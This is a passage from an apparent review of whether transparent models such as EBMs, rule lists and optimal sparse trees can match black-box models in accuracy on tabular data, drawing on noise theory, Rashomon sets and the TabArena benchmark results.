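gap after flips = (1 − 2r) × gap before flips

If r is 0.25, the gap halves. A black box's accuracy falls from 94% to 72% and a transparent model's from 90% to 70%, so the gap shrinks from four points to two. Gaps in AUC shrink by the same factor if the two outcomes are equally common.

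A smaller gap is also harder to detect. Flipped labels don't change which cases the models disagree on, so the standard error of the difference stays about the same. Detecting a gap half as large therefore takes about four times as many test cases. Some ties on noisy data are probably small gaps that the test could not detect.

Real noise is uneven, and it affects the gap between two models only in the cases where they disagree. If a black box's whole advantage comes from applicants whose outcome is nearly certain, noise among the other applicants doesn't reduce that advantage. Noise in the test outcomes also can't close a gap entirely unless the noise rate r reaches 0.5. A 20-point lead would still be 10 points at r = 0.25, so when two models nearly tie, the gap must have been fairly small to begin with.

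### Diminishing returns

Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, gives a reason to expect a small gap. He argues that the first, simple steps of modelling capture most of the pattern, and that later refinements have less and less left to find. Suppose every input has a correlation of τ with the outcome and ρ with each of the other inputs. Hand's formula then simplifies to

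share of variation explained by d inputs = dτ² / (1 + (d − 1)ρ)

If each input has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome and with every other input, the first input explains 25% of the variation in the outcome, the second adds 8.3 percentage points and the third adds 4.2. Even an unlimited number of inputs could not explain more than 50%, because each new one mostly repeats information already in the others.

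This overlap also means that the exact weights matter little, which statisticians call the *flat maximum effect*. Hand considers scores that are weighted averages of standardised inputs, with no negative weights. Any such score's correlation with the equally weighted average is at least the smallest row average in the inputs' correlation matrix. If four inputs all have correlations of 0.8 with one another, the two scores' correlation is at least (1 + 3 × 0.8)/4 = 0.85. This helps explain why a scoring system can round its weights to small whole numbers and still rank people well, at least when its inputs are strongly correlated.

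For evidence from real data, Hand picked ten datasets at random and compared linear discriminant analysis, a method from the 1930s that classifies by a weighted sum, with the lowest error rate he could find in the literature. These are five of the results, as percentages of cases misclassified:

| | Always guess the commonest class | Linear discriminant | Best published | Share of the improvement |
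|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image segmentation | 76.0 | 8.3 | 1.4 | 91% |
| Satellite images | 75.8 | 16.0 | 8.5 | 89% |
| DNA splice sites | 47.5 | 5.7 | 3.3 | 95% |
| Diabetes | 35.0 | 22.1 | 19.8 | 85% |
| Heart disease | 56.0 | 14.1 | 14.1 | 100% |

The last column shows the linear method's improvement over guessing as a percentage of the best method's improvement. It was at least about 85% on all ten datasets and usually above 90%.

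The journal published several replies. In *Comment*, Friedman (2006) pointed out that the linear method's error rate in the same table was at least 45% higher than the best method's on more than half of the datasets, and nearly six times as high on image segmentation. He wrote that if a machine that reads zip codes makes twice as many errors, the post office pays twice as much to deal with misdirected mail. In *Rejoinder*, Hand (2006) accepted that the ratio of errors might be the right measure for a stable problem like zip codes, but not where the population keeps changing.

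The absolute gap is more useful for judging parity. It was 2.4 points or less on seven datasets and about seven points on the other three, which all describe images. These figures only approximate the accuracy gap between transparent and black-box models, because the best published result is partly luck, having been picked from many attempts, and a linear discriminant is not the best transparent model. Friedman noted that a flexible model can estimate probabilities much better than a simple one and still give mostly the same yes/no answers.

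Returns from added complexity don't always diminish. *Elaboration on Two Points Raised* (Holte, 2006) compared one-level and two-level decision trees on 15 datasets, and on four of them the second level added more accuracy than the first. For chess endgames, the first level added 13.9 points and the second added 20.8, presumably because one fact about a position is of little use without the others.

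Stine (2006), in *Comment*, constructed an example with four inputs, each weakly correlated with the outcome. One input explains 3% of the variation, two explain 11%, three explain 24%, and all four explain 100%. The example disproves any general law of diminishing returns from adding inputs, but it doesn't show that simple models predict less accurately than complex ones, because the perfect model is the sum of the four inputs. Stine's results with bankruptcy data do count against simple additive models, because his regression predicted much worse without interactions.

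Hand thinks that intricate patterns are rare in practice because people choose inputs that they expect to be informative. It is much easier to think of a column that predicts default by itself than of two columns that predict it only in combination. Gayler (2006), a credit-scoring consultant, adds in *Comment* that lenders have to justify each input, which is easier if it predicts default by itself, and that analysts construct interactions by hand where they think they need them. If Hand and Gayler are right, simple models often match complex ones on tabular data partly because people select the columns this way, which they don't do with the pixels of a photograph.

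Hand also argued that small gains can vanish before anyone benefits from them. He fitted a tree and a linear discriminant to 2,500 customers with two-year loans from a British bank, then tested both on later customers. The tree did better at first, but its lead had begun to fade by about the 40,000th customer. The bank would have had to wait two years to learn how the first loans turned out, so it could not have started using either model much before the lead began to fade. A benchmark with a random test split would have shown only the early lead. Friedman replied that modern methods have settings that limit how closely they fit the data, and an analyst who expects such drift can tighten them. The experiment used one dataset and no modern black box, so it is more a warning about random splits than evidence that transparent and black-box models are equally accurate.

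### The Rashomon set

Gayler saw the flat maximum as a freedom, because a lender with many equally accurate scorecards can choose among them on other grounds. Rudin's theoretical case for parity extends this idea to all kinds of model. The *Rashomon set* contains every model in a chosen class whose training error is within a small margin θ of the best:

Rashomon set = all f in F with error(f) ≤ lowest error in F + θ

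Breiman took the name from Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The *Rashomon ratio* is the size of the Rashomon set divided by the size of the whole class. If a class has a million trees and 2,000 of them are within one percentage point of the best, the ratio is 0.2%.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, considered a simple class of models inside a complex one. If the complex class's Rashomon set contains at least one simple model, then restricting the search to simple models raises the error by little more than θ, given enough data. This is nearly true by definition. Showing that the set contains a simple model is harder, and a large set doesn't guarantee it. For example, millions of neural networks may classify a set of photographs equally well while no short rule list is nearly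 as accurate.

The argument therefore depends on the assumption that for every good complex model, there is a simple model that makes almost the same predictions. A wide enough Rashomon set must then contain simple models, just as a circle with a ten-mile radius must contain a town if every point on the map is within ten miles of one. The assumption is plausible for additive models on tabular data with few interactions. It fails where the outcome depends on intricate combinations of inputs, even if there are many good complex models.

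Measuring the Rashomon ratio is hard, so Semenova and colleagues suggest checking whether several different methods score about the same on a dataset. If they do, a simpler model may well exist. The check is much more informative if the methods include a simple one, because neural networks can also tie with one another on images. Semenova and colleagues hypothesize, but did not prove, that large Rashomon sets are common in real data.

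### From noise to simpler models

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, try to explain why noisy data should have large Rashomon sets. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Random flips make a model's errors more variable. A model that is wrong 10% of the time has an error variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. After a quarter of the outcomes flip, it is wrong 30% of the time and the variance is 0.21.
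2. With more variance, training error becomes a less reliable guide to error on new cases. In their bound on the difference between the two, the main term grows with the square root of the variance, so in this example it increases by about half.
3. An analyst who uses cross-validation notices the overfitting and switches to simpler models. When the team added flips to four real datasets, the best depth for a CART tree fell, and boosted models needed fewer trees.
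4. A larger fraction of the simpler class is close to its own best model. The team proved this for trees under certain assumptions and observed it on 14 datasets for trees and six for linear models.

The first step is well supported. The bound in the second step is only an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that overfitting gets worse. The experiments with CART are better evidence for that step. The last step is weaker than it may seem, because "good" means close to the best model in the same class. On the chess endgames, a large share of one-split trees might be nearly as good as the best one-split tree, yet all of them would still be much less accurate than a deeper tree. The case for equal accuracy therefore depends mostly on the third step, where the analyst finds that simpler models do at least as well on new data.

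Noise also enlarges the Rashomon set when the model class stays the same, as the factor (1 − 2r) suggests. If a quarter of the outcomes are flipped, a tree that was two points less accurate than the best becomes only one point less accurate, so it enters a Rashomon set with a one-point margin. Semenova and colleagues tested this on 12 datasets by flipping up to 25% of the outcomes, and the number of good trees rose on average. They acknowledge that the evidence linking noise to larger sets comes mostly from experiments like this.

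The effect of choosing that tree depends on where the noise comes from. If chance decides the outcome, the tree lowers accuracy by one point. If the flips are clerical errors, the tree is still two points worse at predicting the truth, but the errors obscure the difference. This is a particular worry when arrests are used to measure crime. Semenova and colleagues cite estimates that between 8% and 38.5% of the labels in real datasets are wrong. In a problem with two outcomes, random errors at those rates would shrink the measured gap by 16% to 77%.

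Later work by some of the same researchers, *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning*, proves that noise acts like a penalty on complexity. The formula for flips shows why. CORELS minimises error plus λ for each rule, and after flips it minimises

r + (1 − 2r) × error + λ × rules

Dropping the constant r and dividing by (1 − 2r) leaves the original problem with a penalty of λ/(1 − 2r). With λ at 0.005 and r at 0.25, each extra rule would have to correct mistakes on 1% of the cases, measured against the clean outcomes, instead of 0.5%. The program therefore chooses a shorter list when the data is noisy, even if a longer one describes the underlying pattern better.

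### What a restriction to transparent models can cost

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, start with DARPA's chart and ask when such a trade-off would occur. They avoid defining interpretability. Instead, they suppose that someone has marked some of the models in a class as interpretable, before seeing the training data, and that the program may choose only from those. The error of a fitted model has two parts:

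error = approximation error + estimation error

Approximation error is the error of the best model in the class. Estimation error is the extra error from having to choose a model using a limited sample. Restricting the class can never reduce approximation error, because the full class contains every model in the smaller one. But it can reduce estimation error, because a smaller class offers fewer ways to overfit.

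Suppose the best black box would be wrong 20% of the time and the best transparent model 21%. On a small dataset, estimation error might add four points for the black box and one for the transparent model, so the transparent model would be wrong less often (22% versus 24%). With millions of cases, estimation error nearly disappears for both, and the black box wins by about one point. XGBoost's small but consistent lead on the large Kentucky dataset fits this pattern. A transparent model that ties on a few hundred cases may fall behind as the data grow, unless its approximation error is just as low.

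Flexibility also adds much more estimation error on a noisy problem than on a clean one. This error usually shrinks in proportion to √(C/m), where C measures the flexibility of the class of models and m is the number of training cases. If the best model in the class is almost never wrong, the error can shrink in proportion to C/m, which is much faster. When C/m is 0.01, for example, √(C/m) is 0.1. However, this analysis assumes that the program only minimises training error, and modern black boxes have settings that limit their flexibility. A well-tuned black box may therefore behave like a simple model on noisy data, in which case the two would tie and the transparent model would have no advantage in accuracy.

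A good simple model may also exist but be too hard to find. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a set of three rules, slightly longer than IBM's, that classifies every case correctly. If a widely believed conjecture in computer science is true, no program can reliably find such a rule set in a reasonable time as the number of inputs grows. But a program can quickly find a much longer formula that works by listing every "A or B or C" condition on three inputs and keeping the ones that hold for all the positive cases. With 20 yes/no inputs, each of which can appear as "yes" or "no", there are 40³ = 64,000 conditions to check. This formula needs more data to learn and may be far too long to read.

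This result describes the worst case, and CORELS did not have this problem with the Broward County data. But the result complicates a definition in *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), which says that a trade-off arises when none of the accurate models is interpretable. In practice, people also face a trade-off when an accurate, interpretable model exists but their software can't find it.

A measured gap doesn't show whether a better transparent model exists that would close it. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 drug-research tasks, where random forests beat Chipper, a transparent model, by an average of less than 5% in accuracy and 0.1 in AUC. The overview calls this gap modest, though it could be several times the one-point margin that researchers often use.

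### The Fragile Families Challenge

The clearest example of outcomes that no method predicted well comes from sociology. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020) describes how 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for families in a long-running American study. The teams had thousands of variables recorded between a child's birth and age nine. The outcomes were the child's school grades and perseverance at 15, whether the family had suffered material hardship or been evicted, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or joined a training scheme. The organisers scored the predictions on families whose outcomes they had withheld from the teams.

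The best R² was only about 0.2 for material hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The best entries predicted only slightly better than a benchmark regression with four inputs: the mother's race or ethnicity, her education and marital status at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or of something closely related. The size of the errors depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the technique, so different methods tended to make large errors on the same families.

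R² is a little hard to interpret for the yes/no outcomes, though the predictions are not good by any measure. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, which reanalyses the challenge, points out that layoffs affected 21% of the training families and evictions only 6%, so the scores for these two outcomes are not easy to compare.

The result fits the theory that noise produces ties, but it doesn't prove that the noise was irreducible. The models were trained on about 2,000 families with known outcomes, which is very few for a flexible model with thousands of inputs, so estimation error could also have limited the black boxes' accuracy. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families in depth to find out what the data had missed (*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, 2024). Interviews can suggest why a prediction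 failed, but they can't measure how much better a model could have done with more families or different questions.

Better inputs can raise the accuracy that models can reach. *Large language models predict cognition and education* used essays by people born in Britain in 1958, and the models' predictions were close to or better than those from genetic data or expert assessment. An essay contains information that a survey's columns leave out, and in that study a black-box model was needed to extract it. A tie between simple and black-box models on the survey columns alone would not have revealed this advantage.

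## Additive models against gradient boosting on tabular data

If noise explains why transparent models tied with black boxes on the FICO and Broward County data, they should fall behind on tables where the inputs nearly determine the outcome. Testing this takes many datasets, well-tuned black boxes and the strongest transparent model available. For tabular data, that is usually the EBM, which combines curves for single inputs with terms for pairs of inputs. The natural comparison is gradient boosting, which also adds up small trees, but each tree can combine several inputs.

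### Fitting an EBM

Yin Lou, Rich Caruana and colleagues worked out the method in two papers, one in 2012 on curves alone and one in 2013 that added pair terms. Suppose a lender fits an EBM to past loans with a default rate of 20%. The program proceeds as follows:

1. It gives every applicant the same starting risk of 20%. Each applicant's *residual* is the actual outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment) minus the predicted probability, so defaulters have a residual of 0.8 and repayers −0.2.
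2. It fits a tiny tree to the residuals, using only debt. Suppose the tree splits at 35% of income, and the default rate is 30% for the third of applicants above that level and 15% for the rest. The average residuals are then +0.10 and −0.05.
3. Dividing these by 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 converts them to log-odds, +0.625 and −0.313. The program takes only a small part of that step, say 1%. The debt curve rises by about 0.006 above the cut and falls by about 0.003 below it.
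4. It recalculates the residuals and does the same with late payments alone, then with account age alone, then with debt again. It goes round like this for up to thousands of rounds and stops when predictions on held-out cases no longer improve.

Each tree uses only one input, so the program can add all the debt trees together into a single curve. Rotating through the inputs in small steps matters when the inputs are correlated. If the program finished the debt curve before starting on late payments, it would attribute all of the effect the two inputs share to debt.

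Next, the program fixes the curves and looks for pairs of inputs that explain the residuals. The 23 inputs in the FICO data form 253 pairs, and fitting a full heat map for each would be slow. Lou and colleagues found a faster way to score the pairs. For each pair, the program splits each input at one value, which sorts the applicants into four blocks, and predicts the average residual in each block. It tries many positions for the splits and scores the pair by the largest reduction in squared error they achieve. It then keeps the highest-scoring pairs and boosts small two-input trees on them, in rotation as before.

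Rudin and colleagues call additive models very powerful when trained with boosted trees, which tend to work well without much adjustment. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) shows that different fitting methods can produce different curves from the same data, so a bend in a curve may not reflect a real pattern. Accuracy seems to depend less on the fitting method. *GAMI-Net* (2020) builds the curves and pair terms from small neural networks, and on 20 regression datasets its predictions were about as good as an EBM's. The networks tend to do better when the true curves are smooth, and EBMs when the curves have steps.

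### What curves and pair terms cannot represent

Take three independent inputs, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the outcome be

y = x₁ · x₂ · x₃

Knowing x₁ doesn't help predict y, because x₂x₃ is equally likely to be +1 or −1. Knowing both x₁ and x₂ doesn't help either, because y still depends on the sign of x₃. Every curve in an EBM is therefore flat and every heat map is blank, so the model gives each case a probability of 50%. A tree with eight leaves, one for each combination of inputs, always predicts y correctly.

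Combining the terms doesn't help. For any function g of two inputs, the average of y · g is zero, since the third input is independent of g and averages zero. It follows that no sum of curves and pair terms has a lower log loss than a constant 50%. (Yes/no accuracy is a different matter. The score −(1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃) has the correct sign for seven of the eight combinations. But it is so far out on the eighth, where all three inputs are +1, that a program minimising log loss would never choose it.)

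Gradient boosting can represent this pattern but may have trouble learning it, because no first split reduces the error except through chance imbalances in the training data. If an analyst suspected the pattern and added the product as a fourth column, logistic regression would predict perfectly.

Real interactions between three inputs usually show up partly in the curves and pairs. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* describes a measure called the *additive share*, the fraction of the variation in a black box's predictions that a sum of one-input curves can reproduce. It is zero for the product above. If the inputs are independent, the share is an upper limit on how well any additive explanation can imitate the black box. But inputs in real tables are correlated. Excluding the type of explanation that defines the share, nearly half of those tested on real data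 exceeded the limit. A low share therefore suggests interactions but doesn't prove that an additive model would predict badly. The direct test is to fit both kinds of model to many tables.

### TabArena's datasets and ratings

Erickson and colleagues began with the 1,053 datasets used in 13 earlier benchmarks and kept 51 for TabArena. They rejected duplicates, very small tables, tables made from images or text, and tasks that nobody had meant as prediction problems. They also rejected 68 otherwise suitable datasets because a random test split would have been wrong for them.

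The tables TabArena rejected included 118 versions of physics equations and 62 versions of another artificial formula, most of them from a collection called PMLB. Including them would probably have favoured black boxes, because outcomes computed from formulas often have little or no noise and many interactions. Billa and colleagues also draw on PMLB, but they use its real-world data. The 51 tables TabArena kept have between 748 and 150,000 rows.

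The 16 methods include three gradient-boosting programs, five ordinary neural networks, three tabular foundation models, the EBM and linear models. Erickson and colleagues fitted about 25 million models, trying up to 201 settings for each method. The comparison was fair to the EBM. Its developers supplied the range of settings, and its software overran the one-hour limit in a small fraction of trials, which gave it a slight advantage. None of the EBM's developers were on the team, though some team members had helped build rival models.

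These are some of the Elo ratings. A default random forest has 1,000 points by definition, and the margins of error are roughly ±25. "Averaged" means the final prediction is a weighted average over several settings.

| | Default | Tuned | Tuned and averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1246 | 1349 | 1569 |
| LightGBM (gradient boosting) | 1206 | 1450 | 1532 |
| CatBoost (gradient boosting) | 1432 | 1475 | 1489 |
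| EBM | 1202 | 1236 | 1292 |
| Random forest | 1000 | 1150 | 1201 |
| Linear or logistic regression | 856 | 882 | 919 |

A lead in Elo converts to an expected win rate:

win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−lead/400))

In the last column, LightGBM leads the EBM by 240 points, so it should win about 80% of the time. The EBM should beat a random forest 63% of the time and a linear model 90% of the time. In the published scores, LightGBM does better on 37 datasets and the EBM on eight, and they tie on the other six to the precision given. Counting each tie as half a win, LightGBM wins 78% of the time, close to the expected 80%.

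With default settings, the EBM and LightGBM have about the same rating. Tuning and averaging then add 326 points to LightGBM's rating but only 90 to the EBM's, so a researcher who compared an EBM with untuned LightGBM would wrongly conclude that the two methods are equally accurate. Untuned boosting does not always tie with the EBM, however, because CatBoost with default settings is already rated 140 points above the best EBM.

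Erickson and colleagues also measure the size of the gaps. On average across datasets, the best method's error is 14.4% lower than the EBM's, 8.3% lower than LightGBM's and 30.6% lower than that of linear models. By this measure, the EBM is much closer to the best black boxes than linear models are, but it is still less accurate than they are.

### The gap on each dataset

The averages don't show the large differences between datasets. This table gives scores for the EBM and LightGBM, both tuned and averaged. The last column is the best score by any single black-box method at any level of tuning.

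| | Measure | EBM | LightGBM | Best black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer churn | AUC | 0.924 | 0.920 | 0.932 |
| Diabetes | AUC | 0.840 | 0.837 | 0.844 |
| Give Me Some Credit | AUC | 0.865 | 0.867 | 0.867 |
| Coupon recommendation | AUC | 0.807 | 0.845 | 0.852 |
| Protein structure | RMSE | 4.23 | 3.38 | 2.91 |
| Airfoil noise | RMSE | 1.94 | 1.45 | 1.07 |
| Phishing websites | Log loss | 0.357 | 0.247 | 0.222 |

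On Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 150,000 borrowers, choosing the EBM lowers AUC by 0.002. In predicting airfoil noise, the EBM's RMSE is 80% higher than that of the best black box, a tabular foundation model.

TabArena has 30 datasets with a yes/no outcome. Sorting them by the difference in AUC gives these counts:

| EBM's position | Against LightGBM | Against the best black box |
|---|---|---|
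| Level or ahead | 10 | 1 |
| Behind by 0.001 to 0.005 | 13 | 11 |
| Behind by 0.006 to 0.010 | 4 | 8 |
| Behind by more than 0.010 | 3 | 10 |

The right-hand column is somewhat unfair to the EBM, because the best of so many rivals is chosen after the results are known, and its score partly reflects luck. The column also leaves out other transparent models. On two small datasets, about blood donors and fitness classes, logistic regression nearly matches the best black box, while the EBM is at least 0.01 behind.

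Whether transparent models match black boxes on tabular data depends on how large a difference in AUC counts as a win. Black boxes win 10 of the 30 comparisons with a margin of 0.01, which is consistent with parity, but 18 with a margin of 0.005, which is not. Nobody fixed a margin before seeing these results, so a fair reading is that transparent models typically lose between 0.005 and 0.01 in AUC on yes/no problems.

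The EBM matches black-box models much less well when the outcome is a number. Across 13 such datasets, its RMSE was slightly lower than LightGBM's on medical insurance costs and up to 4% higher on four others. On the remaining eight, its RMSE was 8% to 33% higher than LightGBM's and 12% to 80% higher than the best black box's. Those eight datasets include house prices in two places, diamond prices, wine ratings and the temperatures at which materials become superconducting.

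The EBM matched or beat LightGBM on three of the eight datasets with three or more classes. Its log loss was 3% higher than LightGBM's on one dataset and 11% to 45% higher on the other four.

The contrast between the yes/no and numerical datasets remains when both are compared in percentages, which can exaggerate a gap, so the change of units doesn't explain it. With error on the yes/no datasets defined as 1 minus AUC, the EBM's error was at least 8% higher than LightGBM's on only about five of the 30, compared with eight of the 13 numerical datasets.

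### How far noise explains the pattern

Physical measurements such as airfoil noise fit the theory about random noise in data well. Five inputs describe the wing section and the airflow, and the measurements contain little randomness. Predictions of food delivery times also fit the theory. The best black box reduced a linear model's RMSE by only 11%, and the EBM was within 1% of the best.

The yes/no datasets fit this pattern less well. On ten of them, no black box reached an AUC of 0.8, and the best one beat the EBM by about 0.01 on average. On five others, the best AUC was above 0.98, and the average gap was about the same. One reason is that an AUC close to 1 leaves little room for a gap. On airline customer satisfaction, the EBM put almost three times as many pairs of customers in the wrong order as the best black box, though their AUCs were 0.986 and 0.995. The lack of room near 1 can't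 explain large gaps on noisy data, such as software defect prediction, where a foundation model beat the EBM by 0.040.

Some of the losses also have causes other than a lack of complex interactions. When predicting whether Amazon would approve an employee's request for access, the EBM (0.842) lost to logistic regression (0.851) as well as to CatBoost (0.883). Many of the inputs are codes with very many possible values, so how a program handles rare codes may matter more than its ability to combine inputs. For phishing websites, the EBM's log loss of 0.357 is almost the same as logistic regression's 0.358. All the inputs are categories, so a logistic regression with one weight per category is already an additive model, and the EBM's pair terms evidently added almost nothing. Rudin and colleagues note that additive models do not naturally handle more than two classes. Better software might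 reduce both gaps without making the model harder to read.

The range of settings also limited each EBM to about as many pair terms as the table has inputs. The dataset of houses in Miami has 15 inputs, so its EBM used about 15 of the 105 possible pairs. Its RMSE was 23% higher than LightGBM's. More pair terms might have reduced the difference, but they would have made the model harder to read.

### Averaged copies and transparency

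Every EBM score in TabArena comes from averaging the predictions of several EBMs. Even with default settings, the benchmark fits eight copies, each on seven-eighths of the training data. When the outcome is a number, the average is still an additive model, though it may have several times as many heat maps because each copy can select different pairs of features. For classification, the benchmark averages probabilities rather than log-odds, so the result is no longer exactly additive.

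Averaging over different settings adds still more copies. This last stage made little difference to the EBM, raising AUC by no more than 0.005 on any yes/no dataset and cutting RMSE by about 2% at most. A lender who deploys one ordinary EBM to keep the model readable should expect slightly lower accuracy than TabArena reports. The lender would probably lose more accuracy by using a single LightGBM model, since LightGBM gained 82 Elo points from the last stage and the EBM gained 56.

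### Why another large comparison found no trade-off

TabArena's results seem to conflict with those of Kruschel and colleagues because the two studies address different questions. Kruschel and colleagues, who found no strict trade-off between transparency and accuracy in 68,500 model runs on 20 tabular datasets, were challenging the belief that only black boxes can be highly accurate. An additive model that does well on a fair number of datasets refutes that belief, as do TabArena's results for churn, diabetes and credit. TabArena's ratings, however, count wins, so a method can rate poorly even if it loses most comparisons by only tiny amounts.

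The two studies also compare different models. Kruschel and colleagues tested seven kinds of additive model, while TabArena has only the EBM. The best of seven on each dataset will usually score higher than any one of them, partly because smooth curves suit some data and stepped curves suit other data, and partly by luck. Kruschel and colleagues compared their additive models with seven commonly used models, whereas TabArena's leaders include recent neural networks and foundation models, and also use averaging. The choice of comparison model can reverse the result, since the EBM loses to LightGBM four times in five but beats a random forest more than half the time.

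The mix of tasks also affects how additive models compare. All ten datasets in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* have yes/no outcomes, and six are medical. Such a collection would make additive models look better than TabArena's datasets with numerical outcomes do. Some of these TabArena datasets also appear in earlier studies of additive models. For example, the California house price dataset is the largest of the 20 in *GAMI-Net*. In TabArena, the EBM's RMSE on it is 8% higher than LightGBM's and 15% higher than the best black box's.

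The claim of "no strict trade-off" is therefore correct but modest. It means only that readable models are not always less accurate, and they could still lose some accuracy on most tabular datasets.

### Newer black boxes and harder tests

TabArena's original tests used only random splits. *Beyond IID* (2026) presents a successor, BeyondArena, with 142 datasets chosen from 1,128. Some have more than 100,000 training rows. BeyondArena tests models on later periods in some datasets and on new groups in others, such as a hospital or country missing from the training data. The right split depends on the use. An investigator looking for fraud among past transactions can test on a random sample of them, but a bank that wants to block fraud as it happens has to test on later transactions.

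Three of the 11 methods, TabPFN-2.6, TabICLv2 and TabDPT, are tabular foundation models. They were used without tuning, while the other methods were each tried with 25 random settings. Foundation models significantly outperformed everything else on half of the datasets, and at least one matched the best other method on another 20%. On the remaining 42 datasets, other methods were clearly better. In a regression on dataset properties, only two predicted a significantly worse rank for foundation models, more than 100,000 training rows and a test on new groups. On the 22 largest datasets, even the newer TabPFN-3 was far behind boosted trees and ordinary neural networks. Several of the researchers work for Prior Labs, which makes TabPFN, so they had no obvious motive to exaggerate these weaknesses.

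BeyondArena's only transparent methods are linear and logistic regression, so it doesn't measure how far an additive model such as the EBM trails the best black boxes. It does show that the most accurate black box is now an untuned foundation model on tables of a few thousand rows, and tuned boosting or an ordinary neural network on tables of a million rows. On five of TabArena's 13 numerical datasets, including protein structure and wine ratings, the foundation model TabDPT already had the lowest error of any single method in 2025. The EBM's gap to LightGBM therefore understates its gap to the current best models on many small and medium-sized tables. The live TabArena leaderboard now also includes non-random splits.

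Rankings from random splits may also fail to carry over to new groups. For two grouped datasets in the benchmark, the methods' rankings under random and grouped tests had correlations of only 0.49 and 0.60, where 1 would mean an identical order. A hospital network choosing a model for a new site can't assume that the gap measured at its existing sites will be the same there, whichever kind of model the gap favours. The re-arrest models that lost accuracy when moved between Kentucky and Florida show the same problem.

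### Attempts to make foundation models readable

In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) aim to keep the accuracy of foundation models while letting people see how they reach a prediction. They replace the model's last layer with an explicit weighted average of past outcomes. If the model gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three past borrowers and only the first defaulted, the predicted risk is 50%. They measure how easy a prediction is to inspect by the effective number of past cases behind it. That number is 2.8 in this example and would be ten if ten cases had equal weight. On 55 datasets, their models performed about as well as existing foundation models.

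A loan officer could look up the three borrowers but could not work out why those three counted and others did not, because the weights still come from a large neural network.

*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) presents TICL³, a method that gives each input an explicit contribution to the prediction. TICL³ first fits one linear formula to a foundation model's predictions for the whole table. For each new case, it uses the foundation model's internal representation to find similar past cases, then fits a second linear formula to the first one's errors on them. The sum of the two formulas is the rule for that case, and its coefficients show each input's contribution. Over 386 evaluations, TICL³ was 1.1 percentage points behind TabICLv2, the foundation model it uses, and it beat CatBoost in 266 (69%).

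That is a small loss, but the final formula is only the last part of the calculation. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the contributions do not show how the inputs affect the choice of similar applicants or the fitted coefficients. Each applicant also gets a different formula, so a regulator would have no single rule to check in advance. Neither TICL³ nor the weighted average is transparent in the sense that a person can follow the calculation from inputs to output.

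*Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses a black box, the foundation model, earlier in the process, to help choose which interactions an additive model should include. Once the additive model is complete, nobody needs the foundation model to make or check a prediction. The result still has the limits of additive models. It could capture the product of three inputs only with a three-input term, which a reader would have to view as a stack of heat maps.

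## Very small models: optimal trees and scoring systems

Additive models are usually too long to remember, but a tree with seven leaves or a scorecard with five lines of points is small enough. The quality of the software that builds the model matters more at this size, because a small tree has too few later splits to make up for a bad first one.

### Optimal sparse decision trees

CART and similar programs grow a tree *greedily*. At each step they pick the question that best separates the outcomes straight away, and they never go back to change it. GOSDT, named after the paper that introduced it, *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2020), scores whole trees instead. It looks for the tree with the lowest value of

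R = (share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of leaves)

This is the same trade-off CORELS makes for rule lists. Suppose 300 of 1,000 past applicants defaulted and λ is 0.01. A tree with a single leaf predicts repayment for everyone, so its R is 0.30 + 0.01 = 0.31. A first split on late payments creates two groups, and each is a smaller problem of the same kind. Say the best subtrees found so far for those two groups have a combined R of 0.22. If the program can show that the groups from a first split on account age have R values of at least 0.10 and 0.13, it discards every tree that starts with account age, because their R is at least 0.23. It also stores each group's solution. Applicants with many late payments and high debt form the same group whichever split comes first, so the program solves that group only once.

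As with CORELS, a finished GOSDT search proves that its tree is optimal. If the search is stopped early, GOSDT reports how far its best tree could be from the optimum. It can find the eight-leaf tree for the three-way product that additive models fail to capture, because it evaluates whole trees rather than individual splits. On Monk 2, a classic test dataset, Rudin and colleagues show a 16-leaf tree from CART and a 9-leaf tree from GOSDT.

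Optimal trees are usually only modestly more accurate than greedy ones. Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, cite earlier comparisons in which the gain was one or two percentage points on average and ten on some datasets. This weakens Rudin's objection that Breiman used CART, a greedy method. Forests beat his single trees by 9 points on letters and 11 on handwritten digits, and a better search would probably have closed only a small part of those gaps.

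### Guesses from a black box

GOSDT needs yes/no questions, and every possible cut-point in a numerical input is a separate question. The 23 inputs in the FICO data become 1,917 questions, and nine inputs in a Dutch re-arrest dataset become 53,890. To make the search manageable, McTavish, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles*, first fit a boosted model and use it to guess where good trees are:

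- They keep only the cut-points that the boosted model uses. They then remove the least important one, refit the model, and repeat until its training accuracy drops.
- They limit the depth of the tree, usually to between two and five levels of questions.
- They assume that no subtree can beat the boosted model on any group of cases. If the boosted model gets 40 of the 1,000 applicants wrong within one group, the program treats 0.04 + λ as the lowest possible R for that group and stops once it gets there.

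On ProPublica's re-arrest data, with trees of up to five levels, GOSDT hit a 30-minute time limit without these guesses, and the best tree it had found by then was right on 65.7% of test cases. With the guesses, it took about 26 seconds, and its tree was right on 68.1%. The finished tree makes predictions without the boosted model.

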